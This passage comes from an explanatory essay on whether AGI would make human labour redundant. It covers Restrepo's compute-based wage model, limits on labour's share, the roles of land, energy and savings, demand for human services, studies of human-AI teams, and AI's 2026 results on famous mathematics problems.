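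Smith replied to this objection that a society with more AI is richer and wants more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. That is true of AI's total value, but the doctor's pay depends on the value of one more unit of AI, which can fall while the total rises. Water, for example, is worth more to a city than diamonds, but an extra litre is nearly free.

He accepts a different limit to his argument. People need energy even though they don't need compute, and AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this, and when he reposted the essay in 2026 he described it as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres can use. According to a comment on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, a person's comparative advantage exists "only in theory" if the resources that keep her alive could produce more work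 running AI.

Smith also hopes that chips will stay scarce for reasons unrelated to energy, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But each generation of factories has produced far more computing power than the last, so compute has become cheaper.

### From multiplying to adding

Restrepo worked out what happens to wages when the capacity claim is true and compute keeps growing without limit. In his model, people or compute can do any kind of work, and the amount done is

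X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one person. If α is 10, then 30 units of compute do the work of three people. For physical work, Q also covers the energy that the machines use. If customers prefer a human therapist, α is higher, because the AI must be good enough to make up for not being human.

A finite α makes automation feasible, but companies will automate only if it pays. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

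Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, must expand or become ever more valuable if output is to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows without limit, and his possible examples include crafts, hospitality and academic economics. In the long run compute does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. If only people did one kind, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it was worth using compute for it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves because the compute has better uses.

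A small example shows what this does to wages. Suppose 100 workers build houses, which takes planning and construction, and the number of houses is the square root of the product of the two. Later, 5,000 units of compute become available, each able to replace one worker, at first only in planning and then in construction too.

| | No AI | AI can only plan | AI can do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses built | 50 | 707 | 2,550 |
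| Wage, in houses per worker | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Workers' share of income | 100% | 50% | 2% |
| Houses lost if all the people stopped working | 50 | 707 | 50 |

While AI can only plan, output is √(5,000 × 100) houses. Because people and compute are multiplied, doubling the compute raises wages to 5 houses. Once AI can also build, output is (5,000 + 100)/2 houses. People and compute are now added, so doubling the compute almost doubles the number of houses but doesn't change wages.

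In this final state, a worker earns what the compute she saves could have produced elsewhere. Restrepo writes the wage as A × CEU. A is the output from one more unit of compute, and CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the compute needed to replace her at the hardest task she can do. If AI needed a hundred times as much compute for plumbing as for bookkeeping, a bookkeeper who could also fix pipes would earn a hundred times as much by becoming a plumber. Supplementary work that only people still do pays less than the compute to replace them would cost, since otherwise companies would automate it.

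Strictly speaking, the redundancy claim is false in Restrepo's model, because the 100 workers still add 50 houses, as many as they did before AI. But those houses are 2% of the total, and the percentage shrinks as compute grows. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in the economy he describes.

### How small labour's share could get

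In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can't be larger than

human compute / (total compute + human compute)

where human compute is the amount needed to replace everybody. Estimates of what a brain does range from about 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second. If replacing a person takes 10^16, replacing 8 billion people takes 8 × 10^25.

| Total compute, in operations a second | Limit on labour's share if replacing a person takes 10^15 | If it takes 10^16 | If it takes 10^18 |
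|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 10^28 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10^30 | 0.0008% | 0.008% | 0.8% |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10^18 as the computing power of all human brains combined. In Restrepo's paper, that figure is the highest estimate for a single brain, so the article makes human work look billions of times less significant than it should.

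Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. Reaching 8 × 10^25 would take about 44 years if capacity grew by 29% a year, as it did from 1980 to 2007, or 16 years if it doubled every year. In *Discussion*, the published response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that such growth will last. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits.

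The brain may also be a poor guide to how much compute AI needs. If replacing one person took the brain's 10^16 operations a second, the world's total compute of 10^21 operations a second could replace only 100,000 people. But Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI alone might be able to run 20 million AI researchers. If their estimate is even roughly right, AI needs far less compute than a brain for at least some expert work, and labour's share could become tiny much sooner.

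### An hour of work in dollars

A worker's wage can't stay above the cost of the compute that could replace her. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip performing 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour. If AI needs 10^16 operations a second to do her job, the most she can earn is $20 an hour. The limit falls to $2 if AI needs 10^15 and rises to $2,000 if it needs 10^18. Uncertainty about how much computation the brain does is therefore enough on its own to put the limit anywhere from a wage too low to live on to what a top lawyer charges.

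In Restrepo's model, wages need not collapse as chips and software improve. Better software reduces the compute needed to replace a person, but it also makes each unit of compute more productive. If AI needed half as much compute for every kind of work, the 5,000 units in the house-building example would do the work of 10,000, and the builders would still earn half a house each. Workers lose when AI's efficiency improves more in their own jobs than in others.

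The rental price of compute can't fall to zero in the model either. Doubling every kind of work doubles output, so an extra unit of compute can always add to output, and its rental price settles at A.

Wages could even rise if AI also does the research, because better technology raises the output of both people and compute. In the earlier example of Restrepo's growth formula, compute grew 10% a year and output grew 15%. His equations imply that wages would then grow 5% a year, though labour's share would still fall towards zero. Smith's claim that AI's time keeps getting more valuable would be right in this case for as long as technology kept improving.

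### Wages before the last task

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group can't end up earning less than they did before AGI. If they did, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce everything by the old methods and earn their old wages. They would gain by leaving, so a competitive market would never pay them less.

However, "before AGI" in this proof means an economy with no compute. Thompson and his co-authors point out that today's economy is already partly automated, and that workers might lose by moving from there to full automation. The house builders' wage, for example, falls by 86%, from 3.5 houses to 0.5, when AI learns construction. Restrepo's result still holds because they earned 0.5 at the start. His model therefore doesn't show that average wages would be higher after AGI than they are today.

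The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied this drop in more detail in 2024. Their central idea is a race between automation, which leaves fewer tasks that only people can do, and the growth of capital, which makes the remaining tasks more valuable. The table extends the house-building example to many equally important tasks and shows wages relative to an economy without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Wage with 50 units of compute per worker | Wage with 5,000 units per worker |
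|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 71 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 215 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 295 |
| 98% | 1.0 | 93 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, the whole wage gain has disappeared by the time AI can do 98% of tasks. At that point people are no longer scarce even in the work that only they can do. With more compute, wages rise much higher and fall later, but more steeply. In a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek likewise expects AI to raise wages until automation reaches some threshold, after which they collapse.

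Korinek and Suh also describe scenarios in which wages could rise forever, because people could always move on to more complex tasks that machines couldn't yet do. Smith, summarizing their model, notes that wages explode or collapse depending on whether a few such tasks remain.

This is why optimists and pessimists can both appeal to the same economics. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers should hope AI greatly outperforms them at the jobs it takes. The right-hand column of the table shows why, but the article assumes that AI won't take every job in the near or medium term. International Center for Law & Economics' *Why Humans Are Probably Not Headed for the Glue Factory* objects that arguments for collapse depend almost entirely on the assumption that AI will "eventually be a perfect substitute". That objection is correct, because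 if there are even a few essential tasks that AI can't do, the outcome in the bottom row will never occur.

How suddenly wages fall also depends on what was holding automation back. If the software is ready but compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that companies automate one task at a time and wages change without sudden jumps. If compute is plentiful but the software is missing, companies automate as soon as somebody writes it, and wages can drop suddenly. Until then, workers whose tasks AI can't do may earn a large premium. Lichtenberg sees something like this in American construction, where workers on data centres earn about 32% more than those on other sites, although a building boom would raise their pay with or without automation.

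### Land, energy and subsistence

Restrepo's guarantee depends on people and compute being the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need farmland and fuel, and the people in it would have to outbid data centres for them. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, builds his argument on this. He uses a standard production function,

Y = A L^a K^b W^c

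where L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital, W is land or any other resource that nobody can make more of, and A is now the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of n^(−c).

If c is zero, wages stay the same, as in Restrepo's limit. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages and a millionfold expansion cuts them to a quarter, unless technology improves enough to compensate. Barnett thinks technology might compensate for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, the scarcity of land lowers wages as the expansion continues.

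In an economy of human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to survive, because people would die and the shortage of labour would raise wages again. If a machine can do a person's work for less than it costs to feed her, as Bostrom also expected, wages could stay below subsistence.

Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. His argument about land gives little support to the earlier date. If land's share of income, c, stayed at 0.1, labour and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut wages to a tenth of their current level. Wages would fall sooner if, as land became scarcer, its share rose.

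A crash in wages within twenty years would more likely come from his other mechanism, in which companies can add AI workers much faster than they can build factories and railways. If a is 0.6, having a hundred times as many workers with the same capital would cut each worker's earnings by 84%. The fall could be quick, but it needn't last, because AI workers could also build factories.

In response to the worry about land, Restrepo argues that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and the returns to land together would still rise, and that people own the land. That is some comfort to a farmer who owns her fields, but a tenant in a city would see her wages fall and her rent rise.

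### Where the savings come from

Falling wages could also harm the economy as a whole. *Robots Are Us*, a paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues first circulated in 2015, describes how smart machines might impoverish everyone in the long run. Workers save part of their wages, and those savings pay for the next generation's capital. If machines push wages down, the young save less and the capital stock shrinks, leaving the economy with smart machines but too little of everything else. Benzell and his co-authors found that carefully designed redistribution could prevent this, but that blunt measures such as mandatory open-source technology could make it worse.

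Whether the decline happens depends on who else is saving. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can pay for itself. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year and must invest 200 to continue automating. Workers earn 600 and save 10% of it, while the owners of machines earn 400 and save 40%. Total savings of 220 cover the investment, but the owners provide only 160, so automation still depends on the savings of the workers it is replacing.

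If further automation then raises the owners' income to 550, they save 220 and no longer need anybody else's savings. Edhan and Hellman call this point "breakaway". It can come even if total output has fallen, say to 950, because it depends on how much income goes to owners who reinvest it.

Breakaway doesn't determine what happens to workers. In Edhan and Hellman's model, adding artificial workers lowers total labour income if they are close enough substitutes for people, and raises it otherwise. If physical capital earns a third of income, labour income falls when the elasticity of substitution between artificial workers and people is above 3.

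Pay and the number of jobs can also move in opposite directions. Edhan and Hellman treat a job as a bundle of tasks that needs a person if even one of the tasks does. If each job has ten tasks and machines can do 90% of all tasks, about 65% of jobs still need a person, but that share falls below 10% when machines can do 99%. Total labour income can therefore collapse while the few remaining workers earn as much as before, or more.

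Bostrom noted that people can both work and own capital. On similar grounds, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, predict that full automation will make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse. All three work for a company that sells automation. Their prediction depends on who owns the machines or can tax them.

### Pay and jobs in 2026

American figures for 2026 are consistent with the start of this process, but they do not show that AI is responsible, since inflation and shifts between industries also affect them. Labour's share of business output outside farming fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026). Wages after inflation fell 0.4% in the year to June. A falling labour share can also go with rising wages, as the subtitle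 of *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) indicates.

Studies that compare occupations disagree. Economists at the investment firm Apollo found that pay in jobs highly exposed to AI grew 6.7 percentage points less after 2023 than pay in other jobs, with no clear effect on employment. But only 11 of the 321 occupations they studied counted as highly exposed, and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute considered the sample too small to establish a connection.

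The job site Indeed found the opposite. Vesti.bg's *AI може да не е взел работата ви* reports that advertised pay had risen about 46% since 2021 in the occupations most exposed to AI and 25% in the least exposed. Both results can be true, because advertised pay covers only new jobs and Indeed's period starts before ChatGPT existed.

The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from a Stanford study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Their August 2026 update found no widespread displacement, but it found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Critics of the original 2025 study argued that technology companies had overhired during the pandemic and that higher interest rates then hit the same kinds of job. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu sees mounting evidence that AI is affecting entry-level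 work, but no convincing evidence yet of meaningful effects on wages.

Other research suggests the effects so far are modest. Potts (2026) reports in *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* that research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found workplace AI falling short of the industry's claims. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues fitted a model to recent data and found that AI and workers strongly complement each other. Even when they cut the cost of adopting AI by 90% in the model, long-run unemployment stayed below 6.5%, partly because workers retrained.

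None of this can confirm or refute a prediction about full automation. Someone watching the economy in the earlier table as AI went from doing half of all tasks to 70% would see wages rise and could correctly conclude that AI complemented workers. The same economy would lose all of those gains by the time AI did 98% of tasks. Missing jobs for young programmers don't show that AI will eventually do everything either, because partial automation can also eliminate jobs. Occupations in which AI can already do every task cheaply would be more informative, since they would show whether pay falls to the cost of the compute.

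## Work that people want done by people

Some customers pay partly to have a person do the work. A machine could match a cellist note for note and still disappoint an audience that had come to hear somebody play. If people want enough such services, they could go on paying one another even after AI can do every job as well as they can. This is the best remaining argument against the redundancy claim, but it depends on how much people would spend on human providers and whether they would keep doing so as machines improved.

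### Reasons for wanting a person

In performance and sport, audiences want to see what people can do. Motorcycles are faster than any sprinter, but people still watch the Olympic 100 metres. The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, suggests that spectators judge an achievement against ordinary human ability, so a machine that performs better doesn't replace the human achievement.

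In care and companionship, people may want someone to share their feelings. Susskind distinguishes between understanding how another person feels, which machines do increasingly well, and sharing that feeling, where he sees no progress. A dying man might want a human hospice visitor because a person can feel what he feels.

Buyers of handmade or authored objects care where the objects came from. Craft fairs remain popular even though Amazon sells similar goods, nearly always for less, according to *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation. The paper also mentions a supposed Picasso that had sold for $2 million before it turned out to be a forgery. The forger was also human, and the buyer had paid for Picasso in particular, so the example suggests that famous artists will stay in demand but is little evidence of demand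 for human work in general.

Law or custom reserves some offices, such as judge, juror and elected official, for people. Some philosophers argue that only a person can take responsibility for a verdict, or that a defendant should be judged by a fellow human being. A defendant can't pick a cheaper machine judge, so these jobs depend on voters and legislators continuing to reserve them rather than on customers' tastes. Susskind points out that anyone who defends human judges partly for their results would have to accept a machine whose results were good enough.

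A job reserved for a person can also become a formality. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, warn of "liability laundering" in professions where a person must answer for the work. For example, a hospital might employ one doctor to sign a thousand AI diagnoses a day. She would take the blame for mistakes while contributing almost nothing to the diagnoses.

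### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess players have lived with superior machines for longer than almost any other professionals. Before IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov wondered whether tournaments and sponsorship would survive such a defeat. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero trained by playing itself for a day, then played a hundred games against the best existing program without losing.

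People stayed interested in human chess even though engines play far better. At the end of 2022, the New York Times reported that chess hadn't been so popular since the 1972 world championship, and Chess.com passed 100 million members that December. Engines have their own championships, but far fewer people watch them.

Chess's much larger following hasn't brought larger world championship prizes. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, before engines had caught up with them. The 2024 championship had a prize fund of $2.5 million, which is less than half as much after inflation. Players may be no worse off overall, since they now have other sources of income, such as streaming.

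Chess is strong evidence that demand for human performers can continue after machines surpass them. But it is a tiny profession, with only about 2,000 grandmasters in its history. And when people care only about the result, such as finding the best move in a position, they use an engine instead of a person.

### What a human label is worth

Researchers can separate the value of a human maker from the quality of the product by telling buyers different things about who made it. Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas had people bid for art prints and varied what they told bidders about how much AI was involved. In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas reports that being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one. He thinks buyers regard anything made with AI as endlessly reproducible, whatever the seller promises. McGurk and Khachaturov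 add that even slight AI involvement lowered bids a great deal.

Researchers have found that people rate identical pictures more highly when the label names a human artist. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* describes a study in which consumers preferred human labour for certain products.

The newest experiment found the opposite. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran three studies with 1,025 people. Participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. They had three rounds of changes and could test the game between rounds. For comparison, an AI model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent and did no testing. Consumers then stated how much they would pay, up to $1, to play a finished game for at least a minute instead of the plain game it started from. A random price determined whether they had to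 pay, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

In the first study, consumers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the participants' games. They also offered less for games by professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators than for the AI's, though the gap was smaller. The professionals had expected offers for their games to be 17 cents higher than for the AI's.

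Telling consumers who had designed each game made no measurable difference. Across the studies, the AI's games were worth 6.8 cents more than the human ones when consumers didn't know which was which, and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling consumers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human games either.

These results are evidence against the idea that people will pay extra for any human involvement at all. They are weaker evidence about work done entirely by people, because the human designers had also used AI, and the label said so. If a little AI is enough to put off buyers, as the art auctions suggest, consumers may have thought of every game as an AI product. Playing a stranger's arcade game for a minute also gave them little reason to care about its maker. Conlon and Schwardmann say it is unclear how far their findings extend to music or books. People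 probably prefer human work for some products but not others, and many ordinary purchases are more like the arcade game than the art print.

### Imitation

Consumers in the game experiment couldn't tell the AI's games from those designed by people. They put the chance that a person had designed a game at 59.3% for the AI's games and 58.2% for the human ones. Where buyers pay more for human work, a seller can therefore profit by passing off AI work as human.

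McGurk and Khachaturov want governments to treat verifying human work as part of the labour market's infrastructure, with records that auditors can check and workers can take from one job to the next. Checking that a person did the work is easiest when the customer can watch it being done. Chess organisers already search players for hidden phones, because the audience wants to see the players' own moves rather than an engine's. It is much harder to check that a novelist wrote her own book.

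People may also choose a machine without being deceived. Many have become attached to chatbots such as Replika while knowing that nobody is there. McGurk and Khachaturov think this happens mainly where people had no human company, and that it threatens therapists and teachers less. That may be true of today's chatbots, but tastes can change. Susskind suggests that people might even come to value a piece of music because an AI made it, if it drew on more human experience than any one composer could have.

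### Restrepo's therapist and sick child

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that does everything the best human therapists do, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He asks whether the patient would still insist on seeing a person, and whether parents would refuse superior AI medical care for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

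Parents surely wouldn't refuse AI treatment, because they want their child to get well. But a nurse could sit with the child while an AI diagnosed and treated her, and Restrepo's example gives no reason to think the parents would send the nurse away. Imas describes a similar future for doctors, in which machines do everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient.

Whether a program can replace a therapist depends on what the patient wants. If she wants her panic attacks to stop, she should choose whatever treatment works best. If she wants another person to know what happened to her, a better program doesn't help. In that case the compute needed to replace the therapist, Restrepo's α, is infinite, and his upper limit on wages doesn't apply.

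Chess engines, for example, have become much stronger since 1997, but they are no better as substitutes for a human world champion. AI with more compute might still draw the audience away by producing something they would rather watch. Restrepo's assumption is therefore more plausible for broad wants, such as an entertaining evening, than for particular services.

Restrepo expects that people may keep jobs in hospitality and live performance, but with that limit on their pay. If customers would refuse a machine at any price, performers' pay could keep rising with customers' incomes.

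### How much of their income people would spend

Suppose machines do all work except human services, and all the money people spend on those services goes to the workers who provide them. The table shows what those workers earn as the economy grows, under three assumptions about their customers.

| Total income | Customers always spend 20% | The share halves with each tenfold rise in income | The amount never rises |
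|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 20 |

In the second column, labour keeps 20% of income however large the economy grows. Workers now earn roughly 60% of income, so as a group they would be better off once output had more than tripled. In the third column, their share falls to 5%, though they still earn far more than they do now. In the last column, their share falls to 0.2% and their earnings never rise.

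Not all of the money spent on human services reaches workers. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell, reports that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in those industries less than 0.6%. Owners may also reinvest much of their income in machines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Imas and Trammell in June 2026, pointed out that using machines to build other machines creates no demand for human baristas. If people reinvest half of all income and spend 20% of the rest on human services, workers receive only 10% of the total.

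Trammell shows that even a mild taste for human services could in theory push labour's share towards 100%. His example measures satisfaction as

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. However many machine-made goods people have, they get at most 10 units of satisfaction from them, and human services can add at most 1. But machines keep producing more, so another machine-made item eventually becomes almost worthless and its price collapses. If L stays at 1, labour's share of spending is 9% when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

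Trammell doubts that people will have enough goods and spend the rest of their money on human services, because inventors keep adding new kinds of goods. A Mongolian economist in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest on singers. Instead people invented cars and smartphones. AI could speed up such inventions. Human services also take up customers' time, so even a free concert has to be better than whatever a machine could offer that evening.

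Imas is more hopeful. The share of American workers in farming fell from about 40% in 1900 to less than 2% now, because food became cheap and people spent their extra income on other things. He cites research attributing more than three quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes. Richer households already spend disproportionately on education, entertainment and eating out, and he expects everyone to spend more on these as AI makes goods cheap. He accepts that labour's overall share of income may still fall.

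In a comment on the essay, Trammell replied that since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent a larger share of their income on human performers than the poor have. People have since become hundreds of times richer, yet the share they spend on performers is still close to zero. This is a good reason not to predict the future from what billionaires buy today. Performers are a narrow test, though, since Imas also counts teachers and nurses. Spending on them has grown a great deal, but mostly while no machine could do their jobs, so it doesn't show that people would pay for a human once a machine could. Imas says the necessary data don't exist. Researchers would have to ask what customers would pay to keep a person in each part of a service.

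### Jobs for most people or for a few

Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans, about 30% of workers, in industries where customers may care whether a person provides the service. That total includes many workers whom customers never meet, such as hotel laundry staff, and others whom customers would happily see replaced by a machine.

Performance can't employ many people, because one performer can entertain millions. In a podcast from EIG (2026), Adam Ozimek describes recorded music as a form of automation that has still left musicians plenty of live work. But a café that plays recordings no longer needs a pianist. Public offices reserved for people are scarce too. The United States has roughly half a million elected officials, about 0.3% of its workforce, and many serve part-time.

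Care and teaching could employ far more people, because an hour of someone's undivided attention takes an hour of work. About half of all Americans have jobs. If each of them spent 30 hours a week with one customer at a time, every American would have to buy about two hours of human company a day. That is conceivable, especially for children and the very old, but people would have to choose it over everything machines could offer. The work might also pay badly. Women, migrants and people on low incomes do much of today's care work, and McGurk and Khachaturov warn that they may not receive any premium paid for human work.

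If there is too little demand for human work, governments could try to create jobs or help people live without them. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, conclude that a planner who wanted to maximise total wellbeing as machines drove wages down would phase out work gradually, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs. As society gets richer, the output from an hour of drudgery adds less to anyone's wellbeing, but the hour is as unpleasant as ever. A popular musician who loves performing would be among the last to stop working.

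This reverses the usual welfare approach of pushing people with low earnings into work. It also requires another way to distribute income. Charoenwong's *Discussion* of the paper summarises its recommendation as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, rather than support aimed at particular groups.

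## Whether people still add anything to intellectual work

A patient may want a human nurse, but hardly anyone minds whether a person or a machine discovered the drug. For most intellectual work, the claim that people will be redundant therefore depends on whether they improve the result. Their marginal contribution to a task is zero if an AI does as well alone as it does with a person, and negative if it does better alone.

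By this standard, a person can work all day and contribute nothing. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. A radiologist checks its answers and overrules it 40 times. If she is right 20 times and wrong 20 times, the two together still get 950 right. If she is right only 10 times, they get 930, which is 20 fewer than the AI would get alone.

### Teams in chess

After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov proposed a kind of chess in which both players could consult a computer. He tried it against Veselin Topalov in 1998 and drew 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier. The computers caught both players' tactical mistakes, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

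In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their skill was knowing which program to trust in each kind of position and which moves to have the programs examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that working well with a machine could matter more than being good at chess.

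The advantage disappeared as engines got better at what the amateurs had been doing for them. In 2017 an engine won a large freestyle event. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly every game in recent world championships has ended in a draw. These draws are ambiguous evidence, because perfect play by both sides would probably always end in a draw and leave a person nothing to improve. Either way, the person now makes little difference to the result.

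### Teams in medicine and forecasting

In a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the teams scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below the better of the person and the AI working alone. But the results varied with which of the two was better alone. In one experiment, people identified 81% of birds correctly, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%.

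Teams of people and AI tended to gain when the person was better at the task and to lose when the AI was better, perhaps because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Teams did better at creating things than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results concerned creation. The experiments ended in 2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks.

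In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors who had it evidently didn't know when to follow its advice. But somebody had already examined each patient and written down the relevant findings, so the trial left out a large part of a doctor's job.

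A person who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its answers if the two are weighted properly. Suppose the AI's forecasts are typically off by 1 point and the person's by 2, and their errors are unrelated. A plain average of the two is typically off by about 1.12, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the person's forecast a fifth of the weight reduces the error to about 0.89. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 or more, no positive weight on the person's forecast improves the result. Errors may well be this closely correlated when people see the AI's answer before forming their own opinion.

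*AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 report from the investment firm Bridgewater, found that human judgement still improved on AI forecasts. The firm's AI was less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets, but combining the two was more accurate than using either alone.

### Famous problems in six months

Mathematics became the most important test in 2026. Less than a year earlier, AI's best-known results were improvements to existing records. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record, from 1969. People supplied the goal and a test of success, and the system searched for a solution.

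After that, AI resolved famous problems in quick succession. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the start of this run to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939. Mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026).

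People could contribute to such results by choosing the problem, steering the search, checking that the computer had proved the right statement, and understanding the proof. The table shows how much of this people did for four results, as far as the published accounts reveal.

| Result | Choosing and steering | Checking by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound related to the Riemann hypothesis (August) | Anthropic asked Claude to try the hypothesis itself, and Claude found something else | Computer check passed; two Anthropic mathematicians studied it |
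| Navier–Stokes (September) | OpenAI set its agents a well-known prize problem | Appears correct, but mathematicians had not fully vetted it in late November |
| OpenAI's manuscripts (October) | OpenAI's staff and an unreleased model | Computer proofs for many; others may contain errors |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | A mathematician chose the problem and the approach, and Claude supplied crucial steps | Computer checks passed; no full independent human review |

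### From a prompt to a theorem

The August result is the best evidence that people's contribution is shrinking to writing a prompt. Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude didn't prove it, but raised the best known lower bound on a closely related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic reported that Claude also offered to write the paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

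On 8 September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its agents constructed a case in which a smooth outside force makes the equations break down. The run took less than four days, according to HotNews.ro's *Dispută în lumea matematicii*, and reportedly used as many as 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. In late November, Gulf News' *Claimed proof of Riemann Hypothesis could qualify for $1 million prize* reported that the proof appeared correct to mathematicians.

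On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. Reports of what they contain range from 377 solved problems to 706 significant results. OpenAI cautioned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. Nobody could read all the manuscripts quickly, so the number of competent readers became the bottleneck, much as human review had at Anthropic once Claude wrote most of the code.

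A short prompt can still draw on a lot of human work. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the proof combined many things "that people had toyed with". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on a rival result about fluids with AI help, credited the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind his programme.

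This is a good reason to give people credit, but a weak argument against the redundancy claim, which is about whether new human ideas would still add anything. AI could still use the existing literature even if every mathematician stopped working.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula overestimates this count by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you are counting up to.

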